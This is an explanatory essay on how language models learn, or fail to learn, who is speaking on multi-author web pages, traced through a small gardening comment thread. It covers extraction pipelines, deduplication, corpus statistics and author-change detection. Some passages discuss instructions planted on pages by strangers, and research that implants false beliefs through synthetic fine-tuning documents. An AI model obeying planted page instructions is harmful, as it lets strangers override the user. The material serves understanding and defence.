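# How language models learn who is speaking in web pages with several authors

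## The question and an example page

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from training on text, much of it from web pages. A web page often contains words from several people, such as a reporter, a minister quoted in the article, readers arguing in the comments and an advertiser. On a screen, names, indentation and boxes show whose words are whose. The software that turns pages into training text often discards the names and layout, so the model receives continuous text. It is an open question how well models learn, despite this, where one person stops and another starts, whether they connect a claim to the person who made it, and whether that connection survives training. A model that mixes up the people on a page can repeat a stranger's mistake as fact or follow an instruction that a stranger planted there.

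Suppose a gardening site carries a short article by Dana Reyes. A reader with the account name moss_42 disagrees with it, Reyes answers, and a spammer arrives last. In a browser the page looks roughly like this:

| Place on the page | Name shown | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Dana Reyes | Tomatoes need regular watering. Water at the base. |
| Comment, indented as a quotation | moss_42 | Water at the base. |
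| Same comment, below the quotation | moss_42 | No need. Spraying leaves at noon stops blight. |
| Reply | Dana Reyes | Spraying spreads blight. |
| Last comment | (no name) | Cheap, click here for seeds |

Without the names and the layout, the same page is a single paragraph:

> Tomatoes need regular watering. Water at the base. Water at the base. No need. Spraying leaves at noon stops blight. Spraying spreads blight. Cheap, click here for seeds

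A reader who has just seen the table can still tell who wrote what in this paragraph, but without the table only the spam is easy to pick out. "Water at the base" appears twice in a row because moss_42 pasted the line to dismiss it, but the repetition looks like an editing mistake. Two sentences about spraying contradict each other, and nothing shows that different people wrote them.

### What a model does with the text

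Before a model can process the page, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of the German word *Energieinhalt* ("energy content"), which takes three tokens. Punctuation is generally a separate unit, and in the previous year's draft, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call it critical for finding boundaries. It doesn't help with moss_42's quotation, because the site marked that with indentation, not quotation marks.

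The model's task is to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Given "Water at the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, presumably a good deal to "base" and very little to "wasn't". During training the correct next token is already there in the text, and Jurafsky and Martin give the penalty at each position as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it:

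$$-\log P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

If the model gave "base" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define the network, to lower the average penalty. The formula doesn't include who is speaking or whether a statement is true. It scores "stops blight" from moss_42 and "spreads blight" from Reyes the same way, and the model lowers its penalty by predicting both. Identifying the speaker can still lower the penalty, since it narrows down what is likely to come next, but the model gets no separate reward for it.

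This first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text and may well not do what the text asks. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example instructions with good responses, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then on problems whose solutions a program can check. In the first of these steps, the penalty covers only the tokens of the response, so this is the first time the training procedure itself treats one party's text differently from another's.

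As a model processes the page, each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called activations. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed while it is in use. To test whether the activations contain some information, such as the speaker of each token, researchers train a small classifier on them, called a probe. Most probes are linear. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the formula as $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns. The formula produces a score for each possible label, which on the gardening page might be "article author", "commenter" and "spammer". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues, who collected activations from the small model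 Llama-3-8B as it processed true and false statements. After some preparation of the data, their classifier distinguished true from false statements in a test set with 94% accuracy.

High accuracy does not prove that a probe detects who is speaking. A probe that assigns "Cheap, click here for seeds" to a spammer may be responding only to the word "click", and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) warns of such shallow cues. One remedy is to keep the words the same and vary only the property of interest. For its role probes, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) used 700 web documents and presented the same text as a system message, a user's message and a tool's output, so that a document's topic could not reveal its role. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers need a further experiment, such as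 altering the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

### Four questions about one page

"Does the model know who is speaking?" can mean at least four things.

It can mean noticing where one person's words end and another's begin, which doesn't require knowing anyone's name. *Better Call Claude* (2025) gives language models a sequence of sentences from Reddit and asks them to write 1 at each boundary where the author changes and 0 elsewhere. The plain-text gardening page has seven sentences and therefore six boundaries. Based on who posted each sentence, the answer is 0 1 0 0 1 1. But the pasted line is Reyes's wording, and a quoted person is a speaker too. If we go by whose words they are, the first change comes after the quotation instead of before it, and the answer is 0 0 1 0 1 1. The second answer is more useful here, though it would count as wrong in a data set built from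 account names.

Claim attribution means connecting each claim to the person who made it. Reyes says that gardeners should water at the base and that spraying spreads blight, while moss_42 says that spraying at noon stops blight. Even a perfect row of zeros and ones is not enough to attribute these claims, because it doesn't show that the article and the reply have the same author. A claim can also belong to someone other than the speaker. If moss_42 had written "Reyes thinks watering at the base is enough, and it isn't", the claim that watering at the base is enough would still be Reyes's, even though moss_42 wrote the whole sentence.

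Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them, and people who argue online often mention their opponents' words. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." The sentence repeats misinformation in order to reject it, and a classifier that misses the distinction may flag it as misinformation. This error is more likely in informal writing, where people often leave out the quotation marks. A system that took every sentence in a comment as the commenter's opinion would make the same mistake with moss_42's comment and conclude that moss_42 recommends watering at the base. An assistant can avoid this mistake without taking sides, by reporting that Reyes advises one thing and moss_42 another.

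Role is separate from speaker, and the page has no role while it is only on the gardening site. Text gets a role when it enters an assistant's input, where software puts special markers around each part to show whether it is the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the developer), the user's message, the assistant's own earlier output or something that a tool returned. If a user asks how to water tomatoes and the assistant's search tool fetches the plain-text page, the page has three speakers but only one role, tool output. One person's words can also have two roles. If the user is Dana Reyes, her question has the user role, while her own article is tool output.

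Authority is a speaker's standing to give instructions that the model should follow. "Water at the base" and "click here" are both grammatically instructions, but the assistant should not follow either just because it appears on the page. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a "chain of command" in which instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and their authority levels determine which applies in a conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier version, in which "untrusted text" ranked last.

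Authority usually matches role, which is why people confuse the two. They differ when the user copies the gardening page into a message, because the spam line then has the user role but the spammer has no more authority than before. OpenAI's first version of the Spec already covered this case. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the passage, which by default treats instructions inside quoted text, in any message, as information. A user can give the quoted text authority by writing "make me a watering schedule that follows the article". Reyes's line then matters because the user asked for it. Authority also doesn't depend on being right. Reyes may know far more about blight than the user does, but the user still decides what the assistant works on.

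### Reading the page and having trained on it

Each of these questions applies to two cases. In one, the model has the page in its prompt. In the other, the model was trained on the page, perhaps a year ago, and now answers a question about tomatoes without the page in its prompt. Training changes the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, so whatever the model picked up from it is lost when the conversation ends.

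When a text is in the prompt, a model can at least use what the text says about a source, though models vary widely in whether they do. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in which a source proposed a wrong answer. The prompt described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. When the stated accuracy went from 20% to 90%, the study's measure of deference to the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. The measure hardly changed for a GPT model and stayed between 25% and 29% for a Qwen model.

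A model may be unable to reverse a fact it learned in training, even if it can easily reverse the same fact when it appears in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description. When they gave the model a description and tested for the name, accuracy was near zero. When they instead put the whole data set into the prompt, accuracy was nearly perfect. The experiment did not include comment threads, but if the same held for them, a model might correctly complete "moss_42 says that" and still be unable to tell who recommended spraying. Plain fine-tuning did produce some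 correct reversals where the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. Adding rephrased and reversed versions of the facts to the training data raised accuracy on the celebrities to about the level achieved with the data set in the prompt.

In another respect, training has a stronger effect than prompting, because it can make a model keep a claim even when the claim is challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible. Another was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Both methods got the model to apply the false fact in related tasks. The researchers then told the model to answer according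 to what it actually believed, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often dropped the claim, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept it, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. This result tells us little about what a model would learn from a single thread, since moss_42 makes the claim in one comment rather than 40,000 documents, and Reyes contradicts it in the next sentence.

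Claims a model learned in training can also affect its behaviour when the prompt doesn't include them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the standard example, in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

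It is harder to tell exactly what a model has kept. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both context and weights by how much each improves the prediction of an answer. Part of any improvement comes from correcting the model's general expectations about what answers look like, and even a context unrelated to the question can provide that part. So a model may do better on tomato questions after training on the gardening page without having stored anything about Reyes. There is some evidence, though, that a claim's source affects what a model learns. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), earlier experiments found that models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training examples confirmed what the reliable ones said. Similarly, if the training data repeatedly confirmed Reyes's advice, a model might come to absorb her claims more readily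 than moss_42's, provided that the training text still showed which claims were hers.

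## What is left of authorship when web pages become training text

Before a model is trained on the page, software downloads it, extracts its text, discards whatever looks low-quality or duplicated, and joins the rest into long blocks. Each step can remove evidence of who wrote what, usually as a side effect, so the training text may no longer show which claims were Reyes's.

### From the page to plain text

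Open training sets get most of their web text from Common Crawl, a foundation whose archive covers 18 years and more than 250 billion pages, according to Essential AI (2025), in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*. Its crawler saves a page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page. In HTML, moss_42's comment and Reyes's reply might look like this:

```html
<div class="comment">
  <span class="author">moss_42</span> <time>3 May, 14:05</time>
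  <blockquote>Water at the base.</blockquote>
  <p>No need. Spraying leaves at noon stops blight.</p>
  <div class="comment">
    <span class="author">Dana Reyes</span> <time>3 May, 16:40</time>
    <p>Spraying spreads blight.</p>
  </div>
</div>
```

So far nothing is missing. The usernames and times are ordinary text between the tags, but the other two clues exist only in the tags. The "blockquote" tag marks the first line as a quotation, and Reyes's comment counts as a reply because it sits inside moss_42's. A program that drops the tags can still keep the names and times, but its output no longer shows which line is a quotation or which comment is a reply.

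Crawling mostly preserves comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that the saved HTML generally includes comments, whereas adverts inserted automatically by ad networks don't reach the extracted text. The gardening site's spammer posted a comment, so the crawl saves the spam.

The next program, the extractor, turns HTML into plain text and is meant to leave out menus, adverts and other clutter, known as boilerplate. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists the different choices of extractor that developers of public training sets have made. C4, RedPajama and Dolma used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, FineWeb used trafilatura, DCLM used resiliparse, and Nemotron-CC used jusText.

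These tools keep different parts of a page. jusText filters each block of text by features such as its length, its links and its share of common words, and it favours full English sentences. It would probably drop a username, and it might also drop "No need." Trafilatura is designed to capture more kinds of content, including comments, while resiliparse applies simple, fast rules to tags and text patterns. When Li and colleagues ran the same later filters on the output of all three, only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. Whether the gardening page ends up in a model's training data can therefore depend on which tool the developers picked.

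Two recent tests compare extractors on discussion pages. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 extractors on seven types of page, with 113 forum pages in the main set. *AICC* (2025) compared two common tools with MinerU-HTML, a small language model that classifies each element of a page as main content or clutter. Both report F1, which is higher when an extractor keeps more of the right text and less of the wrong text, up to a maximum of 1.

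| Extractor | Articles, Foley | Forums, Foley | Forums and Q&A, *AICC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.928 | 0.794 | 0.767 |
| rs-trafilatura | 0.932 | 0.792 | not tested |
| Resiliparse | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.535 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.880 | 0.589 | not tested |
| Trafilatura | 0.924 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

Every tool does worse on forums than on articles. Foley attributes this to many extractors treating any element with a comment-related class name as boilerplate. Both posts in the HTML above have such a class name, "comment". The developer may want that rule for comments under a news article, but on a forum it deletes the content. The two tests give opposite rankings of resiliparse and trafilatura on discussions. They used different pages and scored them differently, so I wouldn't rank those two tools on this evidence.

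Neither score measures authorship. Foley's version ignores word order, so an extractor could put every username at the end of the text without lowering its score. The reference answers also have only one author field for the whole page. A less strict extractor may even preserve authorship better, because usernames and times may well be among the clutter that a stricter one removes. Resiliparse kept 22.8% of the sample phrases it should have excluded, compared with 6.6% for trafilatura. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In their simulation with resiliparse, about 72% of inserted comments survived extraction.

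The HTML tags are less likely to survive. *Dripper* (2025), which describes the method behind MinerU-HTML, points out that stripping them discards cues needed to tell main content from boilerplate. The same tags separated the quotation from the reply. An extractor can preserve some of this structure by converting it to Markdown, where a ">" at the start of a line marks a quotation. But *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that FineWeb's developers ran trafilatura in its plain-text mode. Meta's developers removed all Markdown markers from the web data for Llama 3 because they found that the markers hurt performance. Ordinary quotation marks are part of the text and usually survive these steps, but moss_42 didn't type any.

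Some newer corpora keep more of the page's structure. *AICC* is a 7.3-trillion-token corpus built with MinerU-HTML, which recovers tables and equations much better than trafilatura. Freeburg reports that models trained on this text scored 1.08 percentage points higher across thirteen benchmarks than models trained on trafilatura's. That gives developers a reason to keep markup, though a corpus that preserves tables may not preserve the nesting of replies. Freeburg also found no documentation of how much structural markup remains in C4, the Pile, Dolma, FineWeb, DCLM or Nemotron-CC, even though deleting a heading measurably changes how well models predict the text after it.

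### Filtering, deduplication and packing

Even if an extractor keeps the usernames and times, each on its own line, later filtering can remove them. As a quality filter, C4's developers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. On the gardening page, this rule removes the spam, which has no full stop, but it also removes "Dana Reyes", "moss_42" and both times, leaving only proper sentences with nothing to show who wrote them.

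More recent filters mostly assess whole pages, using length, language, the ratio of symbols to words, repetition, and a classifier's quality score. Of the pages whose ordinary comments had made it through extraction, 7.2% passed all the filters that Graf and colleagues applied. A page assessed this way is kept or removed whole, so moss_42's comment can be removed because of the article above it, and a bad comment can enter the training data along with a good article. Threads in which everyone quotes the previous post presumably do badly on the repetition filters.

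Deduplication can be worse for authorship than deleting every name, because it deletes some names and leaves others. Dolma's pipeline removed repeated web addresses, then repeated documents, then repeated paragraphs. The last step removed 18.7% of paragraphs. Its developers give the byline that appears under all of an author's articles as an example of what this step is meant to remove.

If the gardening page still has the names on their own lines, this software deletes the "Dana Reyes" above the reply because it repeats the one above the article. Her reply, "Spraying spreads blight", then follows moss_42's comment with no name between them. A reader or a model would reasonably attribute both to moss_42, who would seem to recommend spraying and then warn against it. If Reyes writes often, the software may already have processed another page with her name on it, in which case it deletes both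 copies and the article loses its author too. This is less likely to happen to a rare username than to a common one.

Dolma's developers also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders to protect privacy. This affected only about 0.02% of documents and didn't target usernames.

Last comes packing. Developers join the documents end to end, usually with a marker between them, and cut the result into windows of equal length. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives a window of 8,192 tokens. The median forum page in Foley's set has 4,806 characters, or about 1,200 tokens at the usual four characters per token. If the cuts fall without regard to where documents begin, the chance that one lands inside such a page is roughly its length divided by the window's:

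$$\frac{1{,}200}{8{,}192} \approx 15\%$$

With windows of 2,048 tokens, which researchers often use for small test models, the figure is nearly 60%. The second half of a cut thread lacks the article and any name that appeared only in the first half. Even within one window, three of every four layers in Olmo 3 can draw directly on only the latest 4,096 tokens, so when a name is far above the text it belongs to, fewer layers can link the two directly.

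### How much of the text has several authors

This would matter little if pages with several authors were rare. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) provide the best available count in *Organize the Web*. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens that resiliparse had extracted from Common Crawl, then filtered and deduplicated them down to 200 billion. They then used their WebOrganizer system to sort the pages into 24 formats, such as tutorials, news articles and comment sections.

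To sort the pages, the team had Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model, choose a format for each page in a sample. The model was given only the web address and the extracted text, so it too had to recognise a discussion without the layout. The team then trained a 140-million-parameter classifier, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one, and ran it on the whole corpus. Where the large model's confidence was at least 75%, the classifier agreed with it on 91.8% of pages overall and on 80.5% in the worst format. These figures measure agreement between two models, with no human check, so the smaller percentages below deserve some caution. The team originally wanted to separate comment sections from discussion forums, but combined them into one format because the models could not confidently distinguish them.

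The table gives each format's share of tokens in the corpus, followed by its share in what two popular quality filters selected from it.

| Format | Before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
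| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

The two filters have opposite effects on comment sections because they select for different things. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates a page's educational value, and most comment threads aren't very educational. DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a set of good examples. Wettig and colleagues describe these as mostly conversations with GPT-4, and Essential AI adds that they included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A filter based on such examples is likely to favor discussions.

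DCLM-fasttext raised the share of text from comment and forum pages but still removed most of that text. Each filter kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, so by my arithmetic DCLM-fasttext kept about 22% of the text on those pages and FineWeb-Edu about 8%. These figures are for the filters applied to WebOrganizer's corpus. The published FineWeb-Edu data set starts from text extracted with trafilatura, so its share of comments could well be different.

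Developers who choose their mixture by benchmark scores may change these proportions again. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of formats that would score best on two question-answering benchmarks, they arrived at one with 2.8% Q&A forums, more than three times the original share, and 6.2% comment sections.

The 8.3% measures the text on pages labelled as comment sections, which may differ from the share that commenters wrote. Each page gets one label, for its most prominent format, so a blog post with forty comments under it counts as a blog. (The gardening page, with two sentences of article and a short quarrel, could get either label.) Blogs and news articles together make up 31.9% of the tokens, and the table doesn't show how much of that readers wrote. If it were a tenth, their comments would add 3.2 percentage points, more than a third of the 8.3%. The 8.3% can also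 include text that commenters didn't write, since an article at the top of a page labelled as a comment section counts as comment-section text. The labels also don't reflect quotation, so a news article that quotes five people is labelled as if it had one speaker when it has at least six.

The single label also hides part of what the filters do. For example, FineWeb-Edu's filter might keep blogs with few comments more often than blogs with many, and the share of blogs would not show it.

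Essential AI partly remedied this when it labelled 23.6 billion documents. It used the same 24 formats, among other categories, but allowed a second label for pages that fit two. A blog post with comments can therefore be labelled as both a blog and a comment section. The labels still apply to the whole page, so they don't mark the boundary between the blogger's text and the first comment.

### What developers do with whole threads

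Extractors lose the reply structure of ordinary web pages. Reddit comments are available as data that records which comment answers which, so developers have to decide whether to keep that structure.

Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI first released in August 2023, contains 80 billion tokens from Reddit, and its developers tried three formats for them. In the first, every post and every comment became a separate document. In the second, they joined comments from part of a thread into a dialogue between users and kept the opening post as a separate document. In the third, the whole thread became one document, indented like computer code to show which comment replied to which. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on each version and compared them on standard benchmarks. The first format gave the best scores, so Dolma used it.

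That choice removes almost every speaker change, because each document then has only one speaker, apart from quotations. If "Spraying spreads blight" were kept, it would be a document by itself, with no sign that it contradicts anyone. Dolma would have dropped it, though, because it also removed comments shorter than 500 characters, and the entire gardening page is shorter than that.

The developers hypothesize that threads may make poor training text because they need artificial formatting and bring in short and repeated comments. They left better formats to later work. Their explanation seems plausible to me, but it means that the experiment changed both the arrangement of the comments and the amount of weak text. The benchmarks also don't test attribution. They cover things like school science and everyday situations, and a model could do well on all of them without knowing who said what.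 To find out what threads teach about speakers, someone would have to train on the same comments in both arrangements and then test attribution.

Developers have tried other formats, both before and after Dolma. For its OPT model in 2022, Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which cut the data by 66% but left each remaining comment next to the one it answered. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a corpus that includes archived posts and comments. Its developers rebuilt the full hierarchy of each discussion to preserve how people reasoned together. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026) offers 560 million individual messages from Italian forums and Usenet, about 30 billion words, as possible training data.

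Dolma's makers have since used Reddit data that keeps less of the original threads. The training data for *Olmo 3* includes a set called "Reddit To Flashcards", 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, which makes up 5.9% of the mix for a later stage of training. A flashcard made from the gardening thread might ask what spreads blight and give the answer "spraying". The advice would be Reyes's, but the card would not mention her or show that anyone had disagreed.

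## How a model can infer the speaker, and notice when the speaker changes

After software removes the names from a thread, a model can still use the words to guess who is writing. Spammers, for example, write "cheap" and "click" far more often than gardening columnists do. A good guess lowers the model's training penalty.

### What guessing the speaker is worth

Suppose the extractor dropped the names from the gardening page but kept each post on its own line. Let $b(s)$ be the probability that speaker $s$ is writing, given the text so far. Statisticians call this the belief in that speaker. To get the probability of the next token $w$, multiply the belief in each speaker by the probability that this speaker would write $w$, and add up the results:

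$$P(w) = \sum_s b(s)\,P(w \mid s)$$

(Each speaker's probability for $w$ also depends on the earlier text, which the formula leaves out to stay readable.) Once the token is known, Bayes' rule gives the new belief. Speakers who were likely to write that token gain, and the others lose:

$$b_{\text{after}}(s) = \frac{b(s)\,P(w \mid s)}{P(w)}$$

At a line break, somebody else may take over. If the chance of that is $c$, and $n(s)$ is the chance that the new speaker is $s$, the belief at the start of the new line is

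$$b_{\text{new line}}(s) = (1-c)\,b(s) + c\,n(s)$$

Reyes has just written "Spraying spreads blight." To keep the numbers simple, assume that the model is certain of this, that the speaker changes at 10% of line breaks, and that any new speaker is a spammer. The belief in the spammer is then 0.1 when the new line begins. Say that Reyes would start a line with "cheap" with probability 0.001 and a spammer would do so with probability 0.02. The next word is indeed "cheap":

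$$P(\text{cheap}) = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0029$$

$$b_{\text{after}}(\text{spammer}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.02}{0.0029} \approx 0.69$$

A single word has raised the probability that the spammer is writing from 10% to 69%. The next informative word is "click", which has a probability of 0.0005 if Reyes is writing and 0.02 if the spammer is. It raises the probability of the spammer to 99%.

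The table gives the training penalty for both words in bits (logarithms to base 2), so a token predicted with probability one half has a penalty of 1 bit. The table leaves out the comma, which both writers might use.

| Model | "Cheap" | "click" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores speaker changes | 10.0 | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| Infers the speaker | 8.4 | 6.2 | 14.6 |
| Knows the speaker | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.3 |

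Inferring the speaker saves more than 6 bits over two words. Knowing the speaker in advance would save another 3.3 bits, and that figure hardly grows however long the spam continues. The probability that the inferring model gives the text is always at least a tenth of the spammer's, so its total disadvantage can't exceed $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A model that ignores speaker changes keeps losing bits with almost every spammy word.

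If Reyes is still writing, allowing for a spammer adds at most $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.15$ bits to the model's loss. Averaged over line breaks with and without a change of speaker, a printed name would therefore lower the loss of a model that already infers speakers well by at most 0.47 bits per line break. The limit rises with the number of candidates. If any of a thousand commenters were equally likely to be writing, a name could lower the loss by about 10 bits. A name also helps most when the comment is long enough to show the writer's habits but shows them slowly.

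### From the reward to a representation of speakers

The conclusion that models must learn to represent speakers depends on several further premises, some better supported than others.

A model can learn to infer the speaker only if people differ in how they continue the same text and the earlier text contains evidence of who is writing. Both conditions are easy to accept for a columnist and a spammer, and they also seem to hold among ordinary commenters. In *Who Wrote When?*, Boenninghoff, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a German language model to decide whether two comments on the newspaper site Zeit Online were by the same person. They first replaced names, addresses and direct quotations with placeholders. The model was right about 80% of the time.

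Those two premises imply, by probability theory, that a model that uses the evidence can achieve a lower average penalty than one that ignores it. This result concerns the best possible predictions, so it doesn't show that training will find them or that a trained model keeps anything like $b(s)$ in its activations.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Jacob Andreas, 2022) argues that training does produce something of this kind. In Andreas's account, a model that predicts the next word can infer the likely writer's beliefs, goals and other properties, and use them to predict what that person would write next. On the gardening page, the model would infer that the writer of "Spraying leaves at noon stops blight" believes in spraying and will probably defend it. The same idea underlies the hypothesis that models learn truthfulness as a trait of certain kinds of author.

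Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) worked out a mathematical version in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their theory, every training document has a hidden "concept" that determines how its text unfolds, and the model predicts by summing over concepts, just as the formula above sums over speakers. They trained small networks on artificial text generated from a mixture of concepts, and these networks could pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The ability disappeared when all of the training text came from a single concept. So networks learn to infer a hidden source when the training text has several. But each of these documents kept one concept throughout, which makes it more like an article than a comment thread.

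In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on text from a process that could switch among three hidden states at every token. The best possible predictor of such text has to track the probability of each state. A linear function of the network's activations closely recovered these probabilities, including the fractal pattern they form over many sequences. For another process, the activations even distinguished beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next token but to different predictions later on. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce an internal record of beliefs about a changing source. However, the three-state process had fixed rules, whereas the web has an enormous number of speakers, most of whom a model encounters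 only briefly.

### The objection from local word statistics

A sceptic could accept these results and still doubt that models need to track speakers on web pages, because word statistics may already provide most of the gain. In the worked example, a model that infers the speaker gives "click" a probability of 0.014 after "cheap". If the example's numbers describe the training text, we get the same figure by counting how often "click" comes next when "cheap" starts a line after Reyes has been writing. A model could therefore learn this probability as a fact about the two words, without storing anything about spammers.

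The two explanations lead to different predictions when the informative words are further back. Suppose the spammer goes on for another paragraph and finishes with "which you can plant in spring", a phrase that Reyes might equally have written. A model that uses only the last six words no longer has any sign of spam, but one that tracks the speaker still gives the spammer a probability of at least 99% and can predict a link or a price. Counting longer phrases soon becomes impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples.

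The objection is also weaker when someone writes again on the same page. To predict Reyes's reply well, a model has to connect it with her article, even though moss_42's comment comes between them. So local statistics may well account for most of the gain on short comments by people who post once, but less of it in long arguments between the same few people. Research on detecting speaker changes gives a rough idea of how much evidence a model could use beyond a few telltale words.

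### Detecting where the speaker changes

PAN, a workshop series on identifying authors by their style, has run competitions on texts with several authors since 2016. PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) sets the task described earlier, which is to mark each boundary between sentences where the author changes. The documents have three levels of difficulty. Easy documents cover many topics, so a change of topic often indicates a change of author. Medium documents vary less in topic, and each hard document stays on one topic.

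For the 2025 competition, the organisers used Reddit posts about world news, politics, history and legal advice. They removed quotations, links and formatting, split the posts into sentences, and combined sentences into new documents according to how similar they were in topic and style (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*). The documents are therefore not real threads, and they would not contain a pasted line like moss_42's.

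The competition score averages two F1 values, one for finding changes and one for finding places without a change. A program that always answers "no change" scores about 0.44. That score implies that the author changes at roughly 22% of the sentence boundaries in the easy set and 17% in the hard set, so the program is right about four times in five. Twelve teams took part, and a different one came first on each set. The winning scores were 0.959 on the easy set, 0.825 on the medium set and 0.830 on the hard set.

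For 2026, the organisers switched to fan fiction, stories in which amateur writers reuse characters from existing works. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, give the reason that these stories allow longer excerpts on a consistent topic. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, tested several systems on both years' data:

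| System | 2025 easy | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 easy | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.442 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.661 | not given | not given | not given |
| DeBERTa | 0.958 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| Mistral, several sentences | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 0.743 |
| DeBERTa and Mistral | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

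DeBERTa is a small language model that can use the words on both sides of a position, and here it was trained on labelled changes of author. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was not trained for the task, and we can infer little from its scores about the much stronger models of late 2026. For the Mistral system, Sung and colleagues took a model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further to produce similar activations for texts by the same author. They then trained a small classifier on those activations to detect changes.

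The extra training on authors raised the classifier's score on the 2025 hard set only from 0.731 to 0.762. The lower score came from the same kind of classifier, using activations from a version of Mistral that other researchers had adapted for searching text. Much of the information the classifier needed was apparently in those activations already, as we would expect if recognizing how different people write helps a model predict text. The adaptation for search may also have contributed, so the scores don't isolate what a base model learns.

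Scores on the medium and hard sets fell sharply in 2026, despite far more training text and longer sentences. The true fall may be slightly larger than the table shows, since Sung and colleagues chose their settings using the same 2026 data on which they report scores. They suspect that systems did well on the Reddit data by learning which words open a reply. In their sample documents, a new author's first sentence is often "Exactly", "Yeah" or similar. Fan fiction rarely contains such words at a change of author. It is also full of dialogue, and a character's line may differ sharply from the narration before it, even though one person wrote both.

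People on real pages begin replies with words like "Exactly", so such a word is good evidence for a language model that the speaker has changed, even though it is an unwelcome shortcut in a competition about style. The "No need" in moss_42's comment is a cue of this kind. It helps a model notice that somebody new is probably writing, but almost any commenter might have written it, so it doesn't show who.

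More context helped only a little. When Sung and colleagues let the Mistral classifier use several sentences on each side of a boundary instead of one, its score on the 2026 medium set rose from 0.682 to 0.707, and it gained less on the other sets. This fits the sceptic's view that much of the usable evidence is close to the boundary. But the classifier used at most seven sentences on each side, so the experiment doesn't test what a model would gain from a speaker's earlier comments much further up the page.

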